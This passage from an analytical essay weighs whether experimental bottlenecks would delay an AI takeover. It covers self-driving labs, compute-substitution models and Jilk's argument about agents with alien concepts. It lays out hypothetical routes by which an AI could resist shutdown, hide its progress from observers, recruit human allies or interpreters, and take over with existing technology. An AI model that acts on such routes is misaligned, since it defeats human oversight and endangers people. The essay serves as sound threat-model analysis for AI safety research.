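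Yudkowsky and Soares go further and imagine a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI could run biological experiments without waiting for people to carry out its instructions. Developing such a bacterium would take many biological experiments, so the AI would benefit only after doing much of its early work the slow way.

An agent can also skip a test by building something that works whatever the answer is. Relativity predicts that clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground. Light travels 11 kilometres in that time, so a navigation system that ignored the effect would soon be useless. But engineers did not have to confirm the prediction before launch. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers gave the satellites two clocks, one that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not. In the more usual account, a test satellite launched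 in 1977 had a correction that controllers could switch on. They left it off for about 20 days, measured the drift and then turned it on.

The Manhattan Project also pursued several possibilities at once, trying different ways of enriching uranium and developing two kinds of bomb. Physicists were confident enough in the simpler uranium design to use it without a full test, but they tested the plutonium design first. Pursuing options in parallel was extremely expensive, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of uncertainties. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties give 1,024 possible worlds, and few machines will work in all of them. The method also fails if the designer never thought of the true answer.

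### Where simulation fails

An agent that could simulate nature accurately would need far fewer experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI systems that learned to control robots entirely in simulation. Physicists have known the equations for the electrons in ordinary matter since the 1920s, but solving them exactly takes too much computation for all but tiny systems, which is also why nobody could build Wentworth's quantum-field AI.

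Physicists therefore use approximations. To predict the colour of a light-emitting diode, for example, they calculate the material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The computing time for one common method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for a more accurate method grows with the fourth power. If the first method takes one minute for 100 electrons and the second takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons the first takes about two years and the second about 19,000 years. The faster method often underestimates the band gap by about half, and even the slower one can be several percent off.

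AI does not always have to do such calculations. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating the forces that fold it. Gwern argues more generally in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that AI can be powerful even if problems require a great deal of computation, because it can use more computing power and because a small advantage in intelligence may bring large rewards. This is a good reason not to assume that a superintelligence would be harmless. But it would still have to find out how an unfamiliar material behaves, and to learn a shortcut it would need examples from measurements or slower calculations.

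In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram says he thinks the only way to find out what some processes will do is to work through their steps. He calls this *computational irreducibility*. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a pattern whose cells change according to a fixed rule, then had it predict how other examples would continue. It usually succeeded where the behaviour was simple but got the details wrong where it was complicated. Wolfram accepts that even irreducible systems have aspects that are easy to predict, and he thinks science has concentrated on those.

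Irreducibility prevents an agent from skipping steps, but a computer may still go through them faster than nature does. It can calculate a century of planetary motion in seconds. Simulations of molecules, however, usually run much slower than the real process. Each step of a typical protein simulation covers two quadrillionths of a second, so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps.

Chaotic systems pose a different problem, because small errors in measuring their starting state grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, since small errors grow faster than large ones. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses chaos theory to argue that even a superintelligence could not do some tasks well. But engineers can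 often avoid this limit. For example, although the air in a furnace moves chaotically, its average temperature is easy to control.

A simulation can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In the 1980s, the magnesium-doped gallium nitride crystals made for blue diodes didn't conduct because they also contained hydrogen. Even a perfect calculation for gallium nitride and magnesium would have left the hydrogen out. A superintelligence that suspected hydrogen would still have had to examine or heat a real crystal to be sure.

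### What automated laboratories have achieved

In a *self-driving laboratory*, a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter, using small droplets as reaction vessels. According to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*, robots at an American national laboratory let battery researchers run five to ten times as many experiments as is practical by hand. But setting up an experiment on the robot could take weeks, so the researchers have built an AI system to write the robot's instructions.

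These laboratories can also save time by choosing experiments well. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed studies that compared a program's choices with another strategy. To reach the same result, the other strategy needed a median of 6 times as many experiments as the program, with a range of 1.3 to 100 times. In most of the studies, the other strategy was choosing at random, which is a very weak baseline.

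The few comparisons with people are less dramatic. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the program needed 10. Another study compared a program with 50 expert chemists trying to improve the yield of a reaction. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the program was ahead on average. The program found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

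If a laboratory runs ten times as many experiments a day and needs only a sixth as many, it finishes 60 times sooner. Compared with an expert who would need 1.3 times as many experiments, it finishes 13 times sooner. Delays outside the laboratory reduce the gain further. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated protein-engineering project that took six months, partly because of shipping. The usual time was six to twelve months. The project's researchers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

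People still do some of the work. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. The hypotheses involved 16 amino acids, and the researchers selected hypotheses about five of these for testing. People also did some of the physical tasks. Graduate students still fix problems with automated experiments, according to the title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

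### Mathematics needs no laboratory

Mathematicians can check a proof without observing anything, so nearly all the time in a mathematical project goes to thinking. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

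Even if Claude had designed a perfect new drug in November 2026, the usual ten years of clinical development would have lasted until about 2036. Yuval Elani, a researcher in biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN, "Biology is not maths". He thinks AI will eventually need robots that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct, and that such robots are not close to existing.

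Many projects need both computation and laboratory work. The Claude agents could search for a pattern in DNA at computer speed because the sequences were already in a database, but finding out what the pattern does requires a laboratory. Experiments on software also run on computers, though some take a long time.

### How fast could science go overall?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, imagines AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. Research would be only about ten times faster because cells grow at a fixed pace, experiments often have to be done in sequence, and some questions need data that nobody has.

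He expects a speed-up as large as ten times because he thinks a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology. There is perhaps one such discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and the same people often make several. Many could have come much earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks many of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time.

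One participant in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best humans. Amodei partly answers this in a footnote to his essay. He expects AI to help build smarter AI but thinks the benefit will shrink as other limits become more important.

Forethought makes a similar prediction for technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In its simplest model, total research effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. Forethought raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Even in its conservative projection, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. It also expects AI to reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of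 years of human work into planning the most useful experiments.

The allowance for experiments is an assumption. Under Amdahl's law, if more than a tenth of research time cannot be shortened, research cannot become ten times faster, no matter how much thinking is available. Forethought replies that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine made no progress. That is reasonable for a forecast about technology in general, but less helpful to an agent that needs a particular machine, because advances in mathematics would not make up for lacking a furnace needed to build it.

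The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects will take decades to spread, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and learn much of what they need to know only by using it in real conditions. Similarly, all eight of Hebenstreit and colleagues' experts thought that the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit. An agent working alone would not have to persuade a scientific community, but it would face the same delays if it depended on people's laboratories and factories.

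None of these forecasts is about an agent that has to rebuild science from scratch. Modern science has taken about 400 years to develop since Kepler, which a tenfold speed-up would reduce to 40. But very few people did science for most of that time, so a large team of fast thinkers could work at much more than ten times the historical pace. However, Amodei's AI would begin with human knowledge and working laboratories, while Jilk's agent would lack at least the human knowledge.

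### What is left without human records

Jilk's agent could not reuse most old data. For example, it could not look up which proteins laboratories had measured or what a drug had done to patients. But some records need very little reading. The Claude agent noticed the repeats in the virus by looking at text made up of four different letters, and an agent that knew no human language could notice them too. It would not know that the letters stood for DNA, though, and it could not compare the pattern with published work on CRISPR, which the Claude agent did.

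Simulation would become useful only gradually. The agent would have to discover the laws of optics before it could design optical experiments by computer, and it would have to measure many materials before it could learn to predict new ones. Building for every answer the agent considered possible would also work badly at first, because the true answer would often not be among them.

Even without books, Jilk's agent could still run tests in parallel, design experiments that answer several questions and use each result to choose the next test. The programs in self-driving laboratories use numerical results to choose good experiments, but people specify the quantities to vary and the goal. Jilk's agent would have to work out both for itself, and it would need equipment before it could run any tests.

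Building the equipment could easily take longer than running the experiments. In the earlier illustration, 200 successive steps with ten week-long rounds of experiments each took 38 years. If good planning and automation reduced each step to two one-day rounds, the experiments would take 400 days. But if the agent also had to spend a month building new equipment for each step, the total would be almost 18 years. With robots that could build the equipment in a week, the total would be about five years. If the equipment for each step took a year to build, the total would be about two centuries.

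## Would slow science prevent a takeover?

If an agent needed 18 years to rebuild science, it would be harmless during that time only if it could not take over without the science. Jilk's fourth premise is that it could not. An agent that starts out superintelligent does not need science to build better successors right away, but people can still unplug it, so most of the argument depends on what it would have to know about people.

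### What an agent must know to stay switched on

Jilk's 2017 paper argues that an agent attempting a takeover must consider how people might try to stop it, so it has to understand their motives and tactics and predict how they will behave, individually and in groups. It must also know where people think its weak points are, and how they could use the physical world against it. Jilk expects people to find ways to exploit any opponent whose picture of them is too rigid or too simple. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he wrote that an agent with an incommensurable ontology would not even know that people are a threat.

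An agent could learn some of this without human concepts. In 2006, researchers at the University of Washington wore a caveman mask while they trapped several crows. For years afterwards, crows on the campus scolded anyone wearing the mask, including crows the researchers had never caught. The birds learned whom to avoid without having any concept of a research project. An agent that kept records could similarly notice that its clock sometimes jumps forward by several hours, usually just after someone walks up to a certain panel.

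Although bacteria have no concepts, they became resistant to penicillin within a few years of its widespread use in the 1940s. But resistance spread because penicillin killed enormous numbers of bacteria that lacked it. Similarly, an AI could learn to avoid shutdown by trial and error only if people kept restarting it.

The agent would find it much harder to defeat people who are determined to stop it. A trapper could still catch the crows by changing masks. An agent that had learned to guard the panel might not expect someone to cut a cable in the basement, or to feed its cameras old footage while doing so. One such mistake would be enough to defeat it, so Jilk is probably right that an agent with no grasp of human concepts would lose at first.

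It is less clear that the agent would keep losing for decades. Jilk bases that estimate on how long science takes, but people are easier to study than most of nature. They react within seconds, and an agent could watch thousands of them at once. A child who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 58,000 waking hours by the age of ten. An agent observing 10,000 people at once would collect that many hours of observation in less than six hours. The child learns more from each hour, because she takes part in events and has a human brain. Even so, the agent's wait would be much shorter than the ten-year wait for a drug. If it could interact with many people, it might learn to predict them within months or years. By then it would probably have a working grasp of many human concepts, and could start reading the books.

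### Taking over with existing technology

A takeover may not require any new science. In *You aren't really engaging with the evidence*, a participant in an online debate considers a fast takeoff plausible but does not think the danger depends on it. He thinks an AI as capable as a human genius could probably kill off humanity, even if it never improved itself.

People have seized power over much larger groups without inventing anything. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital. His steel, guns and horses were ordinary in Europe. Most of his army in the final siege came from Tlaxcala and other local cities that had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. An AI might likewise rely on existing weapons, computers and organisations, and on people willing to help it.

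Jilk's best reply is that all of this requires human concepts. Cortés had to find out who resented the Aztecs and what they wanted in return for their help. An agent that can't understand a request can't form an alliance, and one that doesn't know what money is can't make much use of a bank account. Premise 4 therefore fails for an AI that understands people, but it could still hold for one that doesn't.

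### People who want to keep it running

Jilk assumes that people would want to unplug the agent, but they might keep it because it is useful, even if nobody understands how it works. Asimov Press points out that chess players trust engines whose moves make no sense to them, because the engines play better than they do. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin, in use for over 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

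An agent with alien concepts could be useful in the same way if people gave it a number to improve. For example, engineers could let it adjust the shape of a simulated wing, reward it for reducing drag, and build the best design. It would not need the concept of an aeroplane to do this.

People might also stop checking a superintelligence's work. In a 2005 chess tournament, two amateurs using three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. According to Asimov Press, a human partner no longer added anything once AlphaZero had mastered chess. If engineering went the same way, a company that insisted on human review would end up with worse designs.

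Asimov Press also argues that people cannot use a discovery they cannot interpret, because it has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators. But metformin passed through all of these. People only needed to know what the drug did, which they could find out by testing it.

In Jilk's defence, being useful would keep the agent running without giving it control. To hide a harmful function in a wing, it would have to know what the engineers would test and what would happen to the wing afterwards. An agent that knew nothing about people or aircraft could cause an accident, but could hardly plan a takeover this way. But it would no longer need to outwit anyone to stay switched on, and it could keep learning.

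### Interpreters and unnoticed progress

An agent with alien concepts might use an AI trained on human text as its interpreter. Cortés similarly relied on interpreters to speak with the Aztecs, because he did not know their language, Nahuatl. He spoke Spanish to Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya. Aguilar spoke Maya to Malintzin, an enslaved woman who also knew Nahuatl, and she spoke to the Aztecs.

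An interpreter could not help the agent if no usable translation between its concepts and human ones exists. But if a translation exists and is hard to find, an interpreter could help a great deal by naming whatever the agent showed it. In the experiments that connected vision models to language models, a few matched examples made a large difference. Asimov Press recommends building a "translation layer" between human and AI science so that people can use what AI discovers. The same software could teach an isolated agent human concepts. People could try to prevent this by restricting the interpreter, but a very capable interpreter might be dangerous even without the alien agent's help.

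The agent might also wait and learn until it was strong enough to act. To hide its progress deliberately, it would have to know what people were looking for, but it could go unnoticed without trying. Jilk expects some warning, because a new system would need time to fill its concepts with content from the world and from human sources, during which people could assess it. He suggests testing its behaviour and examining its internal workings to see whether words and experience activate each other. An agent developing its own chemistry might do badly on all of these tests, and people could easily mistake it for a failed experiment.

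*Foom & Doom 1* gives another reason people might have little time to notice. It argues that a future kind of AI, different from language models, might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, and would probably take over before anyone had put it to use, even inside the company that made it. This estimate covers only the work of building the system. If Jilk is right, the system would still have to spend years learning about the world, but few people might be watching.

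### What software improvement can do

Jilk argues that an AI that improved only its own software would remain confined to its computers and would not threaten humanity's existence. An isolated agent would not learn what copper is from better software alone. But if it could edit its own code, it could test each change at close to the speed of computation by checking whether the change helped it predict its sensor readings. Such changes might let it think faster, run more copies of itself or learn from fewer examples.

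These gains would make its research on the physical world more efficient. For example, if the agent needed two rounds of experiments per step instead of ten, its experiments would take a fifth of the time. But better software would not speed up physical processes such as the cooling of metal.

An AI that already understood human science would benefit much more. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to do AI research could set off a runaway series of improvements without more chips. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often takes a lot of computing power, but they think there may be ways around both obstacles.

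### A formula for the limits of computing power

Tom Davidson examines the problem of computing power in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard formula from economics:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of thinking, and Y is the speed of progress, with all three set to 1 today. The substitution parameter, ρ (rho), describes how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When ρ is below zero, the speed of progress has a limit if only one input grows. Similarly, extra bakers can help keep a bakery's only oven full, but they can't bake more loaves at a time than fit in it.

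Suppose that thinking becomes 1,000 times more abundant, computing power stays the same and ρ is −0.4. Then L^ρ is 1,000^(−0.4), or about 0.063, and

Y = (0.5 + 0.032)^(−2.5) ≈ 4.9

so progress becomes about five times faster. With unlimited thinking, the second term disappears and Y rises only to 5.7. Other values of ρ give very different results:

| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times more thinking | Speed with a million times more | Ceiling |
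|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. The research group Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to about −0.4, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall.

Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates come from comparisons in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. AI researchers can also get more out of their computers by running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early, while a washing-machine factory has no close equivalent. As algorithms become more efficient, the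 same chips can also run more experiments.

Davidson says the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress. He is answering the possible objection that this number is what matters, since such experiments must grow as the models do. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

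Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that the formula should also apply in reverse. The computing power available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If each were a poor substitute for the other, the shortage of researchers should have severely limited progress, but it did not. Davidson found this persuasive against the simplest version of the formula, but less so against a version that counts large experiments instead of computing power.

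Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how well thinking can substitute for computing power in AI research. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. They express substitution as σ = 1/(1 − ρ), where a value above 1 means there is no ceiling on what extra thinking alone can achieve, and 0 means extra thinking is useless without more computing power.

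Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted computing power and −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted large experiments, so the same data support opposite conclusions. The data are also weak, because they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. A later estimate suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs in 2024.

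### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

The latest attempt to answer this avoids having to know ρ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

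They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and put the effect of better algorithms on ability at 6.5. The effect of AI ability on research must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

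Productivity actually seems to rise by less than 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by 2026, which comes to 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect to grow as models improve.

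Other evidence suggests that the feedback is getting stronger. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), recent models make software developers substantially faster, whereas early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of decisions about AI research in which an Anthropic model did better than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

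These results do not show how much faster AI research as a whole has become. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, warns that available benchmarks often do not reflect research at the leading companies, which have already made many of the easy improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer economic model, leaves open whether a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop an intelligence explosion.

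Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* nevertheless predicts a large effect once AI can do all of AI research. It estimates about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. In a version posted as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a million-fold improvement might turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million superintelligent ones working at 120 times human speed. That version expresses little confidence in the exact numbers.

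Even an improvement this large might leave gaps in the AI's knowledge. One commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that experimenting with computer chips doesn't make anyone better at chemistry. He expects an AI after a software intelligence explosion to be very fast, and perhaps very good at learning, but no better than a human novice in fields where it has little data. Davidson agreed that these would be the AI's weakest areas, but thought it could collect more data in a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think AI might accelerate in areas where it can easily check its work, such as software and mathematics, before it does in messier ones.

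This supports part of Jilk's argument, since an isolated agent could become a much better learner and still not know what people or metals are like. But an AI that had learned from human text would start with much of that knowledge. It could become far more capable without new physical science and then use existing technology to act.

Jilk is right that software improvement alone does not give an AI more computers. But Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) that AI could also speed up its own development by improving chip technology and eventually the whole chain of production. These processes might start more slowly, but they could continue if software progress stalled. They depend on materials and manufacturing, so an AI that had human engineering knowledge could use them long before one that had to rebuild that knowledge.

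### Three agents compared

How long people would have before a takeover depends mainly on what the agent can learn from them. The ranges below count time from when each agent becomes superintelligent. They are illustrations based on the stated assumptions, since nobody has measured these delays.

| Agent | What slows it down | Rough delay | Would people have time to notice and act? |
|---|---|---|---|
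| Cut off from all human knowledge | It has to learn about nature and people by observation and build its own equipment | 5 to 200 years, if it needs 200 successive steps, two one-day rounds of experiments per step, and between a week and a year to build the equipment for each | Probably, if they recognise what it is doing and are willing to stop it |
| Alien concepts, but able to translate | It has to find the translation, then run any experiments that human records do not cover | Months to a few years, if learning to translate is about as hard as training a language model and takes several attempts | Perhaps, if they watch for sudden gains in how well it understands people and texts |
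| Trained on human text, like today's leading models | It needs computing power, money and equipment, and people may resist | None from its concepts; perhaps ten years if its plan needs a technology that takes as long to develop as a drug | Only if they act on earlier signs, since it may already know enough to hide its plans |

The range for the isolated agent assumes it has robots from the start. Without them, it might wait indefinitely for people to build what it needed. But the delay could be much shorter than five years if the agent found an interpreter or learned human concepts by watching people, because it would then be in the same position as the agent that can translate.

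Jilk's own theory does not predict a long delay for an AI trained on human text. He considers the conceptual-linguistic faculty a sign that superintelligence may be close. One of his tests is whether a system can use what it reads or hears to get things done outside the computer in varied situations. Current AI agents can do this to some extent, by writing software or placing orders that people and machines carry out. People still dispute whether the agents' words are connected to experience as richly as he requires.

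### What people could do with the time

A slow takeoff would give people time to study failures in weaker systems, improve safeguards and agree on rules, all of which are hard to rush. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the history of the past century happens ten times faster. In it, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

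More time would not make an alien agent easier to align. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth expects that if an AI's concepts start out alien, they will become more alien as it grows more powerful. People would have to use the delay to shut the agent down, contain it permanently or build a safer system. Agreeing to do so would become harder with every year that the agent did useful work without an accident.

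The delay would also apply only to that agent. While it was rediscovering basic techniques such as copper smelting, another company could train an AI on human text. In a footnote, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows that more AI research effort might take a few years to speed up technology, but says this would only postpone the acceleration.

People can also slow AI down. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI progress continues to depend on more computing power, opposition like this could delay an AI trained on human text as well as one with alien concepts.
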